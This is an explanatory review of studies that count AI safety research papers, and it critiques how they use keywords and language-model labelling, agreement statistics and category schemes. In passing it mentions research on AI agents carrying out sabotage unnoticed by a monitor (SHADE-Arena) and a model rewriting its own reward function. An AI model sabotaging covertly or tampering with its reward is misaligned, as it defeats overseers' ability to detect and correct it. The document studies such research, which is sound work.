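Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about harms that appear once people use a product. They searched all the generative AI papers, not only the safety ones, for words related to eight areas: medicine, finance, misinformation, accuracy, disclosure, influence on behaviour, commercial uses and copyright. By fractional count, they found 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' total, and 217 university papers, or 6% of the universities' total.

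University papers outnumbered company papers by 2.3 to 1 across the dataset and by 53 to 8 on misinformation. The counts were closer on accuracy, at 28 to 24. This area covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors. Customers notice both quickly, so companies have an obvious reason to study them.

The search terms were narrow. For medicine, they covered hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so the search would miss a paper on diagnosing patients if its abstract used none of those words. The true share of research on these areas is probably higher than 4% or 6%. The comparison between companies and universities should be more reliable, since the same terms applied to both, unless the two groups describe their work differently.

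Deciding which research concerns a product in use is also difficult. Strauss and colleagues treat testing and evaluation as mainly pre-deployment work. They had two language models check the papers in that category. The models classified about 15% to 35% of the papers as dealing substantively with deployed systems, but both left many unclassified.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons not to study the harms of their own products in public, and that outside researchers lack the data to study them. The counts fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if companies studied these harms thoroughly and kept the results to themselves. The study gives some reason to suspect that companies are publishing less. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, though a delay in adding recent papers to OpenAlex could have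 exaggerated the fall. The *Financial Times* also reported in 2025 that the company was slowing its research releases for competitive reasons.

### Sorting company websites by title

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) is a smaller attempt to measure how much of each company's published research is about safety. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications page. The OpenAI posts start in 2016, the Anthropic posts in 2021 and DeepMind's page in 2023. All three sets end in 2025.

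Finke gave a language model only the titles and asked how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one. This rule discards a lot of information. An item with a 45% chance of being about safety, 30% capabilities and 25% other would not count as safety, even though safety was its most likely topic. Finke then fitted a trend line for each company.

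Safety's share of the output rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke called the fall at Anthropic very robust and suggested that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its output around 2023. He also noted that the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the differences between companies are less certain than the fall at Anthropic.

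Even that trend could result from where Anthropic publishes its work. A reader of the forum copy of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that much of the company's safety work appears only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't searched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic published 20 items on its main site in one year, 12 of them on safety. Two years later it published 40, 22 of them on safety, but 10 of the safety items appeared only on the alignment blog. The true safety share would have fallen from 60% to 55%, while the share on the main site would have fallen from 60% to 40%. Finke agreed that a second version should include the blog.

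Another commenter argued that publications misrepresent how much of a company's research is about safety, which a better search can't fix. Leading companies rarely publish research that makes their main models more capable, but they do publish safety work and, in DeepMind's case, a lot of science. If a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes all the safety projects and 10 of the others, half of its publications are about safety. DeepMind's scientific papers, by contrast, lower its safety share. The commenter thought the important question was how much of the work on frontier language models concerned safety, and that it couldn't be answered with public data.

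Arb Research estimated in 2025 that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five leading companies, while Strauss and colleagues classed 17% of company papers on generative AI as safety and reliability research. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a company's staff includes people who sell products or run data centres, and Strauss and colleagues define safety and reliability research broadly. Even so, funders can't assume from the paper count that 17% of the companies' effort goes to safety.

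### The same companies in different counts

Three of the counts give separate figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Count | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | 62 | 969 | 64 | All generative AI papers, fractional, January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Finke | 86 | 233 | 59 | All items on the company's blog or publications page |
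| Arb Research | 21 | 14 | 13 | Selected safety outputs, late 2024 to late 2025 |

Google DeepMind has almost 16 times as many items as Anthropic in the first row but fewer than Anthropic in the last. This is partly because the counts include different work under Google DeepMind's name. Strauss and colleagues combine everything from Google and DeepMind, including work from before the 2023 merger that Delaney and colleagues left out. Finke's figure for DeepMind covers less than three years. The last row includes only safety outputs that the reviewers chose to list, so it can't show that Anthropic published the most.

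The safety totals differ just as much. Delaney and colleagues count 80 papers, or about 31 a year, while Strauss and colleagues count 383 whole company papers, or about 73 a year. The larger total includes two more companies, papers with a single company author, and research on policy, privacy and social bias, so the difference doesn't show that companies more than doubled their safety research.

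Both studies found a lot of company work on training models to behave as people want, but they differ on what comes next. Delaney and colleagues rank interpretability second, while Strauss and colleagues emphasize testing and evaluation. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in the smaller dataset but accounts for only 4% of the company papers on generative AI in the larger one, where Google and Microsoft dominate. Delaney and colleagues also count an evaluation only if it concerns large-scale risks, and their count of nine evaluation papers would rise quickly if they included ordinary benchmarks.

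The studies found that companies published little on risks from AI agents. Strauss and colleagues describe this research as notably absent, even though their category includes the safety of single agents as well as interactions between agents. However, their search required a term such as "language model" or "transformer", so it would probably miss work like *Melting Pot*, which grew out of research on game-playing agents. They say their results broadly confirm the earlier study, but for Anthropic and OpenAI the confirmation is only partly independent, because some of the data is the same.

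A count's date matters most for the newest research areas. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control up to July 2024. By late 2025, Arb Research listed a control team at Anthropic and a team at Google DeepMind working on loss of control. Anthropic's outputs included SHADE-Arena, which tests whether AI agents can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. None of these counts covers papers from 2026.

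## Sorting papers with language models and checking the labels

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers by hand. That is impractical for 100,000 conference papers, so Roytburg and Miller and Silva used language models for most of the sorting.

### Why keywords aren't enough

A keyword search can't distinguish between senses of a word. "Alignment" may mean lining up images, and Silva points out that "bias" can be social or statistical. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for language models, needed a rule to exclude papers on jailbreaking iPhones.

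Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The safety keywords found 91% of the safety papers, and the ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers. The false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics.

These rates don't fit the full search. If 41% of unrelated papers had matched, more than 6,000 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers would have passed, but only 1,970 did. Perhaps the test counted an ethics paper with a safety keyword as a false positive, which wouldn't matter in a search for both topics. The 91% is probably too high, because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords.

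### A keyword search followed by a language model

Roytburg and Miller's procedure had four steps:

1. They wrote 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and two graduate researchers reviewed the lists.
2. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept those with at least one keyword in the title or abstract.
3. They gave the titles and abstracts of the remaining papers to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, in batches of eight. The model decided whether each paper's main contribution was to AI safety or AI ethics, and it rejected papers that only applied AI to another field.
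4. They divided the 6,442 accepted papers into safety, ethics and mixed.

| Conference | Papers | With a keyword | Accepted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ethics and security conferences | 1,603 | 1,518 | 1,461 |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 10,599 | 613 | 602 |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 |
| Language-processing conferences | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 |
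| Total | 102,329 | 11,746 | 6,442 |

(The study prints 11,831 as the total for the keyword step, but its rows add up to 11,746.)

The keywords matched 13% of papers at NeurIPS but only 6% at ICLR and 6% at ICML, although the three conferences publish similar research. The model then accepted 53% of the NeurIPS matches and 98% of the ICLR matches. Roytburg and Miller don't explain these differences. If the search was stricter at ICLR and ICML, it may have missed relevant papers there, and the model couldn't recover them.

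The last step used the keywords again, although the model had also labelled each paper as safety or ethics. Each paper's score was its number of safety keyword matches divided by its total keyword matches. Papers scoring 1 were classified as safety, those scoring 0 as ethics, and those in between as mixed. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions testing in its abstract could count as mixed. The final set has 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers.

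### Do safety and ethics researchers write papers together?

Roytburg and Miller built this dataset to find out. They scored each author by combining the scores of the author's papers, then drew a network linking coauthors. They left out anyone with only one paper in the dataset, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564.

In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety author and 68.2% for those involving an ethics author.

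Roytburg and Miller seem to have put each author with a mixed record into either the safety or the ethics group, probably the one the author leaned towards. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field, but that can't be right, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) had a mixed record. An exclusively safety author also could never have written a paper with an exclusively ethics author, since the paper would have to be purely about both. The three percentages fit a network with only two groups. For every 100 collaborations within safety, there would be 77 within ethics and 36 between the groups, and 177 out of 213 is 83.1%.

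With that balance of groups, about 51% of collaborations would be between authors in the same group if authors chose partners without regard to field. The observed 83.1% is far higher, but part of the gap comes from the scoring, because writing a safety paper together moves both authors' scores toward safety. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with shuffled labels or rewired links, but neither comparison removes this effect. Shuffling the papers' labels and then recalculating every author's score would remove it.

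They also conclude that the link between the two fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the network's structure and would appear however the authors were divided.

Distance is better evidence of a gap between the two groups. When the labels were random, 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9% under the actual labels. The groups are further apart than expected by chance, but the difference is much smaller than the 83.1% of pairs outside that range suggests.

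### Screening first, confirming later

Silva screened the title and abstract of every paper with a language model instead of keywords. The papers the model kept were then examined in a second pass.

1. Silva collected 69,344 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences and dropped 54 without a usable abstract, leaving 69,290.
2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Silva told it to choose safety or ethics when unsure. It kept 8,374 papers, 3,172 of them as safety.
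3. A later version of the model reread these abstracts with a prompt of about 4,100 words. It scored how central safety or ethics was to each paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal as important as any other, 3 for the main goal. Papers that scored 1 left the study, and 2,182 safety papers remained.
4. In the same pass, the model recorded each paper's research area, methods and evidence, and whether the abstract mentioned harm to people.

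Using the long prompt only on papers that passed the screen cut the cost by about 81%, but it also made the screen's decisions hard to undo. In the second pass, the model could mark a paper as belonging in a different class, but Silva didn't apply these corrections, so a safety paper that the screen had put under ethics stayed there.

### What 85% agreement can hide

To test the labels, Silva gave samples of the papers and the same prompts to Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The samples had 400 papers for the screen and 454 for the second pass, and Silva weighted the results to represent the full set.

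| Decision | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop at the screen | 98% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Broad group of research areas | 85% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Abstract mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Safety or ethics is central enough | 85% | 0.46 | 0.79 |

The last three decisions have the same agreement but very different values of kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

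$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two labellers who each choose among many research areas would seldom agree by accident. Two labellers who both say "central enough" most of the time would agree often, even if neither had read the paper. For this decision chance agreement is about 0.72, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.72}{1 - 0.72} \approx 0.46$$

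Silva doesn't publish the underlying counts, but the figures nearly determine them. The study's model confirmed 77% of the screened papers. To get chance agreement of 0.72, the second model must have confirmed about 91%. For every 200 screened papers, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Second model confirms | Second model drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study's model confirms | 153 | 1 | 154 |
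| Study's model drops | 29 | 17 | 46 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

Almost all the disagreements are papers that only the study's model dropped, so the second model was more lenient. It dropped only 17 of the 46 papers that the study's model dropped. Agreement was still 85% because both models confirmed most of the papers.

AC1 is another measure of agreement beyond chance, and it estimates chance differently. Kappa assumes that labellers who say "yes" 77% and 91% of the time would also guess "yes" that often. AC1 treats such lopsided labels as a sign that most cases are easy and that the labellers rarely guess. With two labels, its chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. Here π is 0.84, so chance agreement is 0.27, and

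$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.85 - 0.27}{1 - 0.27} \approx 0.79$$

Both numbers are correct, and Silva reports AC1 because it is stable when one label dominates. But the kappa of 0.46 is a better guide to whether the second pass can reliably pick out papers to remove. The total of 2,182 depends on which papers are removed, and a more lenient model would probably have given a higher total. The growth in safety research depends much less on those removals, because the number of papers passing the screen rose in the same way.

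Silva then labelled all 131 cases, across 124 papers, in which the models disagreed on a label that the findings rely on. Silva's label matched the study's in 96 of them (73%). On centrality, the labels matched in 29 of 34 cases, which supports the stricter model. On the screen, they matched in only 12 of 30. In the other 18, the study's model had kept a paper that it should have dropped, an error that Silva's instructions made likely.

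Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of their model's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, and the model agreed with one of them on 109 and with the other on 113. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 111 out of 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure seems to be the plain agreement rate. If each of them accepted between 50% and 60% of the papers, the real kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high. All 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the check did not cover papers that the keywords missed.

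### Other language-model counts from 2026

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and mid-2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as safety papers. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS, which hasn't taken place yet.

The 6.1% for 2025 is close to Silva's 6.4% but doesn't independently confirm it. Both studies used DeepSeek models and nearly the same names for the four classes, and they have the same number of papers from these three conferences for 2020, 2022 and 2023. The newer study has no error rates or comparison with human labels, though its team published the prompts and the model's reasoning for every paper. The team also considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found language models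 poor at it.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers, built by following citations. Its author started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models pick out and summarise the ones clearly about safety. The author acknowledges that the database favours topics near the original 350 and underrepresents work that isn't on arXiv. After seeing how many papers there were, the author used a cheaper model for about 70% of the reading, so two similar papers may have different labels because different models read them.

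*The Guardrail* is a website that uses Gemini 3 Flash to tag new arXiv papers every day, to help people find papers to read. Its creator says the model isn't perfect but catches most things. That may be good enough for a reading list, because a reader can skip an irrelevant paper in seconds, but a count based on the tags would include that paper.

### Why small areas are fragile

The safety screen rejected about 66,000 of Silva's 69,290 papers. If none of those were about safety, another classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly accept about 660 of them, equal to 30% of Silva's 2,182 confirmed safety papers.

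The problem is worse for a single research area. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. When only 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong. In Silva's corpus, 0.1% is 69 papers, and several areas, such as AI control, have fewer than 20.

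Papers can also end up in the wrong safety area. Silva's model put 761 papers under interpretability and 18 under monitoring. Mislabeling 2% of the interpretability papers as monitoring would add 15 papers to monitoring, almost doubling it, but would barely change the interpretability count. Silva tested agreement only on the broad groups of areas, which wouldn't detect an error between two areas in the same group. The sample also wouldn't have helped much with the rarest areas. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk have 28 papers in total, so a random 100 of the screened safety papers would contain about one of them.

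If a study measures its error rates, it can correct the total. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

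Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of real safety papers that the model labels as safety. Specificity is the share of other papers that it labels as not safety, so a specificity of 99% means a false-positive rate of 1%.

Silva's screen labelled 3,172 of 69,290 papers as safety, or 4.58%. Assume, for illustration, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

$$\frac{0.0458 + 0.99 - 1}{0.90 + 0.99 - 1} \approx 4.0\%$$

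That is about 2,790 papers. Nobody has measured the real error rates, and small changes in the assumptions matter a lot.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected share | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 4.0% | About 2,790 |
| 80% | 99% | 4.5% | About 3,140 |
| 90% | 98% | 2.9% | About 2,030 |

Losing one point of specificity changes the total by about 760 papers, twice as much as losing ten points of sensitivity. A study of a rare topic should therefore mostly check papers that aren't about the topic, and it needs a large sample of them. If a check of 200 non-safety papers finds that the model wrongly accepted two, the estimated specificity is 99%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 96.4% to 99.7%. With sensitivity at 90%, the corrected total could then be anywhere from about 800 to 3,300 papers.

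The formula doesn't work when a topic is rare enough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a specificity of 96.8% when a model judged whether pairs of comments on a paper were similar, and set the corrected share to zero whenever the observed share was below the false-positive rate of 3.2%. Confirmed safety papers make up only 3.1% of Silva's corpus, so with that specificity the correction would reduce their share to zero.

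An observed count of zero can't be corrected either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked AI agents handling transactions and reported no problems in a batch that contained some. The correction is also unreliable for a classifier that does little better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction's denominator is then close to zero, so a small error in either rate causes a large error in the result.

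The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same in the test sample and in the full corpus. For ETO's classifier, they clearly differed. Its test scores imply a false-positive rate of about one in eight, which would have led it to label at least 12% of all AI research as safety, but it labelled about 2%. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing their test items from the same random sample they use for the measurement.

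### Errors that these checks can't catch

Silva reviewed only the papers on which the two models disagreed. When a question has only two answers, models that are both wrong always agree, so nobody checked their shared mistakes, as Silva acknowledges. For example, both may have rejected an interpretability paper because its abstract used unfamiliar terms. The screen rejected about 60,900 papers. If both models wrongly rejected 1% of them, about 600 safety or ethics papers would be missing, and the agreement rate would still be 98%.

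Shared mistakes are common on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and that more accurate models had more errors in common. Using models from different companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right for 98.4% of questions. Models may share fewer errors when they classify abstracts than when they answer legal questions, but no study has tested this on safety papers.

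A second model that reads the same abstract also can't find what the abstract leaves out. For example, a paper may test a dangerous capability in its fourth section but mention only "evaluation" in the abstract. Silva also limited the text to 2,000 characters. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used titles alone and reported no check of the labels.

Both of Silva's models had the same instructions, including the rule that social bias usually belongs to ethics, so their agreement shows only that they applied the rules in the same way, not that the definition is a good one. Roytburg and Miller told their model to exclude papers about a dataset or survey "without a novel contribution in ethics or safety". A model that interprets this strictly will remove many benchmark papers, making safety evaluations look like a smaller area. Even wording that isn't meant to change the definition can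 change the labels. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) used a language model to decide whether arXiv papers came from universities or companies, and found its answers highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

### The minimum a study should publish

None of these studies publishes everything that a reader needs to check its counts. At a minimum, that means:

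1. The full prompts, including the rules for borderline papers, with the exact model version and settings. Silva used a temperature of 1.0, a setting that allows a model to give different answers to the same question, so a study like this should also report how many labels change in a second run.
2. The number of papers that entered and left each step, by conference and year.
3. The label of every paper, including the rejected ones, so that others can apply a different definition.
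4. A random sample that at least two people have labelled without seeing the model's answers. It should include papers that the model rejected and papers on which two models agreed. If the model was right about 300 rejected papers in a row, the share of wrongly rejected papers is probably below 1%.
5. The table of agreements and disagreements behind each kappa or AC1.
6. Sensitivity and specificity, with the number of papers behind each, and a corrected total with a confidence interval.
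7. A separate check of any small area that the study draws conclusions about. With only a few dozen papers, someone can read them all. Finding the papers that the model missed takes a separate search, for example through the references of the papers it found.
8. The results with at least one reworded prompt. If an area goes from 10 papers to 30, the study should report that range.

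## How the output is spread across research areas

Silva's labels give the most recent breakdown of AI safety research by area. They cover 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and each paper counts once, under its primary label.

| Research area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
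| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Policy, strategy and AI welfare | 28 | 1.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 0.9% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 0.8% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | 13 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
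| Model organisms | 3 | 0.1% |
| Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | 1 | Under 0.1% |

Alignment training means training a model to behave as people want, for example with human feedback. Agent foundations is theoretical work that aims to define ideas such as agency and optimization precisely.

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the papers. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk together account for 28 papers. Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research.

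Some of these counts are lower because Silva collected only main-track papers. This left out the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers often publish new tests for models, so the evaluation areas probably lost the most papers. Silva also left out "findings" papers, which language-processing conferences accept but publish outside the main proceedings.

### How the mix changed between 2020 and 2025

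The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The last two years account for 85% of the papers, so the six-year totals mostly describe research from after ChatGPT's release.

Silva reports that interpretability and monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while agent foundations fell from 18% to 1%. Three groups that include red-teaming, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations rose from 18% to 60%. Silva links this to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers new systems to attack, train and protect.

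The 2020 shares are an unreliable baseline because, with only 34 papers that year, each paper accounts for about three percentage points. Silva warns that shares are unstable in any year with fewer than 50 papers. Subtracting the 2020 and 2025 papers from the six-year totals gives a more reliable baseline, covering 2021 to 2024.

| Groups of areas | 2020 | 2021–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 (56%) | 343 (40%) | 417 (33%) |
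| Attacks, safeguards, evaluations and alignment training | 6 (18%) | About 431 (50%) | About 769 (60%) |
| Oversight, multi-agent safety and policy | 3 (9%) | About 69 (8%) | About 88 (7%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (18%) | 23 (3%) | 8 (1%) |
| All safety papers | 34 | 866 | 1,282 |

The shift from the previous four years to 2025 is in the same direction but much smaller. Interpretability and monitoring fell by 7 points, rather than 23.

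An area's share of papers can fall even when researchers aren't leaving it. Agent foundations stayed about the same size while the rest of the field grew. It had six papers in 2020, about six a year from 2021 to 2024, and eight in 2025, though Silva describes it as having almost disappeared. By contrast, the number of papers on interpretability and monitoring grew 22-fold between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers at the ten conferences rose from 0.3% to 2.1%.

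The rules about which papers count as safety also affect the 2020 mix. The study has only six papers from that year across all the groups covering attacks, safeguards, evaluations and alignment training. Yet Toner and Acharya found that robustness research grew fast in both the United States and China between 2018 and 2020. Much of that research concerned image classifiers, and Silva classes such work as reliability rather than safety. Interpretability research on small models could still count as safety, so interpretability started with a larger share than it would have under a broader definition.

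### Lining up four category schemes

This table matches categories from four studies by content rather than name. The numbers are counts of papers. "Part of" means that the study's category also includes other topics.

| Topic | Toner and Acharya | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How models work inside | Interpretability (5,004) | Mechanistic interpretability (19) | Interpretability and transparency | Interpretability (761) |
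| Attacks on models, and defences | Robustness (most of 6,154) | Robustness (part of 10) | Privacy and security | Red-teaming (422), adversarial robustness (127) |
| Failures in unusual conditions, with no attacker | Robustness (part of 6,154) | Robustness (part of 10) | Testing and evaluation | Mostly outside safety (reliability) |
| Learning what people want | Reward learning (4,039, mainly robotics) | Enhancing human feedback (part of 31) | Alignment | Alignment training (398) |
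| Supervising work that people can't easily judge | No match | Enhancing human feedback (part of 31) | No match | Scalable oversight (113) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No match | Safety evaluations (part of 9) | Testing and evaluation, with ordinary performance tests | Dangerous-capability evaluations (11) |
| Deception and power-seeking | No match | Honest AI (3), power-seeking (3) | Alignment | Scheming and deception (14) |
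| Limiting harm from a misaligned model | No match | Controlling untrusted AIs (0) | No match | Control (2) |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | No match | Unlearning (2) | No match | No match |
| Interactions between AI systems | No match | Multi-agent safety (0) | Multi-agent and agentic safety, with single agents | Multi-agent safety (19) |
| Theory of agents | No match | Safety by design (part of 2) | No match | Agent foundations (37) |
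| Law and policy | No match | No match | Policy and governance | Policy and governance (21) |

(Strauss and colleagues give their category counts in charts.)

Only two rows, how models work inside and attacks on models, have a reasonable match in all four studies. Failures with no attacker fall mostly outside Silva's definition of safety. The row on learning what people want has an entry in every column, but research on robots that copy a person's movements is a poor match for research on training chatbots. Toner and Acharya chose three areas to search for and said that these weren't a complete breakdown of the field, so "No match" in the first column doesn't mean that no such papers existed.

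Category names can be misleading. Strauss and colleagues put adversarial inputs and data poisoning under privacy and security, along with methods for protecting personal data, although a reader might look for adversarial attacks under testing and evaluation, which includes making models robust to minor changes. A comparison of their privacy and security category with Silva's red-teaming would therefore include a lot of privacy research.

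Researchers can also classify the same line of work under areas that seem unrelated. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system tries to do what a person wants without being sure what that is, which gives it a reason to ask. Toner and Acharya included inverse reinforcement learning in their search for reward learning research. Delaney and colleagues discuss the cooperative version under power-seeking, because a system unsure of its goal may have less reason to take power from people.

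### Merging and splitting areas

Interpretability leads Silva's table partly because it is a single area, while research on harmful outputs is spread over several. Red-teaming looks for ways to make a model misbehave, adversarial robustness makes attacks harder, safeguards block harmful requests or outputs, and harm evaluations measure how often a model produces them. Together these four areas have

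$$422 + 127 + 124 + 91 = 764$$

papers, three more than interpretability. A funder interested in protecting chatbots against misuse could reasonably combine them. The three-paper lead means nothing, because the labels aren't accurate enough to support it, but someone using the merged scheme would see two areas of equal size instead of one that is nearly twice as large as any other.

Splitting interpretability has a larger effect. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a list written by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, separates it into three topics: mechanistic interpretability, behavioural analysis and probing (inferring what concepts a model uses), and eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model treats as true, even when its answers differ). If Silva had split the 761 papers this way, red-teaming would have been the largest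 area unless more than 55% of them fell under one topic.

The table shows the three largest areas under several groupings of Silva's papers.

| Grouping | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva's 19 areas | Interpretability (761) | Red-teaming (422) | Alignment training (398) |
| Attacks, safeguards and harm evaluations merged | Merged area (764) | Interpretability (761) | Alignment training (398) |
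| Robustness and human feedback merged, roughly as in Delaney and colleagues | Interpretability (761) | Robustness (549) | Human feedback (511) |
| Ethics papers included, by broad group | Fairness and discrimination (1,778) | Privacy and surveillance (976) | Interpretability and monitoring (779) |

The grouping that includes ethics papers is plausible, since ETO counts research on social bias as safety and Strauss and colleagues include both bias and privacy. Under definitions like these, interpretability could fall from first place to third even if the same papers were still classified as interpretability.

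### How the rule on vision models affects first place

Toner and Acharya ranked robustness first, and Silva ranks interpretability first. Part of this difference probably reflects a change in what researchers work on, because Toner and Acharya's papers date mostly from before 2021, but the two studies also treat vision models differently. The cluster of papers on adversarial examples, many of them about images, made up 72% of Toner and Acharya's robustness papers. Silva excludes robustness work on narrow vision models from safety but includes interpretability work on toy models if it gives general insight.

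The papers that Silva matched with Roytburg and Miller's dataset give a rough idea of how much the rule matters. Silva's first screen put 583 of their safety papers and 153 of their explainability papers in the reliability class. If all 583 were about robustness, adding both groups to Silva's totals would give:

| Area | Silva's count | Reliability papers added | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (red-teaming and adversarial robustness) | 549 | 583 | 1,132 |
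| Interpretability | 761 | 153 | 914 |

Robustness would return to first place, but some of the 583 papers are about estimating uncertainty or formally verifying systems, which not everyone would call robustness. At least 366 of them, or 63%, would have to count as robustness for it to overtake interpretability. The calculation also leaves out reliability papers that Roytburg and Miller's keywords missed, and it mixes papers from the first screen with papers confirmed in the second pass. It can't establish which area is larger, but it shows that the answer could depend on the rule on vision models.

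Robustness is probably also harder to define than interpretability. In CSET's summary of Toney and Probasco's work, "robustness" is widely scattered across clusters, while "interpretability" and "explainability" appear in fewer of them, so anyone counting robustness papers has to make more decisions about which papers belong.

### What a single label leaves out

Many papers use a method from one area to study a problem from another. Suppose ten papers use interpretability methods to look for signs of deception in a model. A study that labels papers by method would count all ten under interpretability, while one that labels them by problem would count all ten under deception.

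Delaney et al. and Strauss et al. gave each paper one category. Silva's model could record a secondary area, but the published counts use only the primary one. Silva also recorded each paper's methods, allowing more than one per paper, and these show some of what the area counts miss. About 820 safety papers analyse a model's internals, but only 761 have interpretability as their primary area, so at least 59 papers that analyse internals are counted in other areas. Similarly, about 467 papers design attacks, and at least 45 of those are outside red-teaming. These figures are minimums because an interpretability paper doesn't have to analyse a model's internals, and some red-teaming papers may use existing attacks.

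Strauss and colleagues saw the same problem in their data. They had a category for risks that appear after release, including persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily), but several well-cited papers on these subjects ended up under alignment or other categories. A separate keyword search, with terms that also covered addictive features and reward hacking, found 22 papers by fractional count. Without that search, a reader could have concluded that the research didn't exist, when it had been classified under other labels.

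In a small corpus, one classification decision can noticeably change an area's size. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues, in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, as overlapping with both power-seeking and model organisms of misalignment. They count three papers on power-seeking and one on model organisms, so moving one paper between these categories could make them equal.

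They also put interpretability work in its own category, even though it could help detect dishonest models. Their three papers on honest AI therefore leave out other company research that might help with honesty. Similarly, they note that almost any work on alignment could reduce power-seeking, but they count only papers that address it directly.

### Group names that don't match their contents

Silva arranges the 19 areas in seven groups, and a chart of the groups can give the wrong impression of what they contain.

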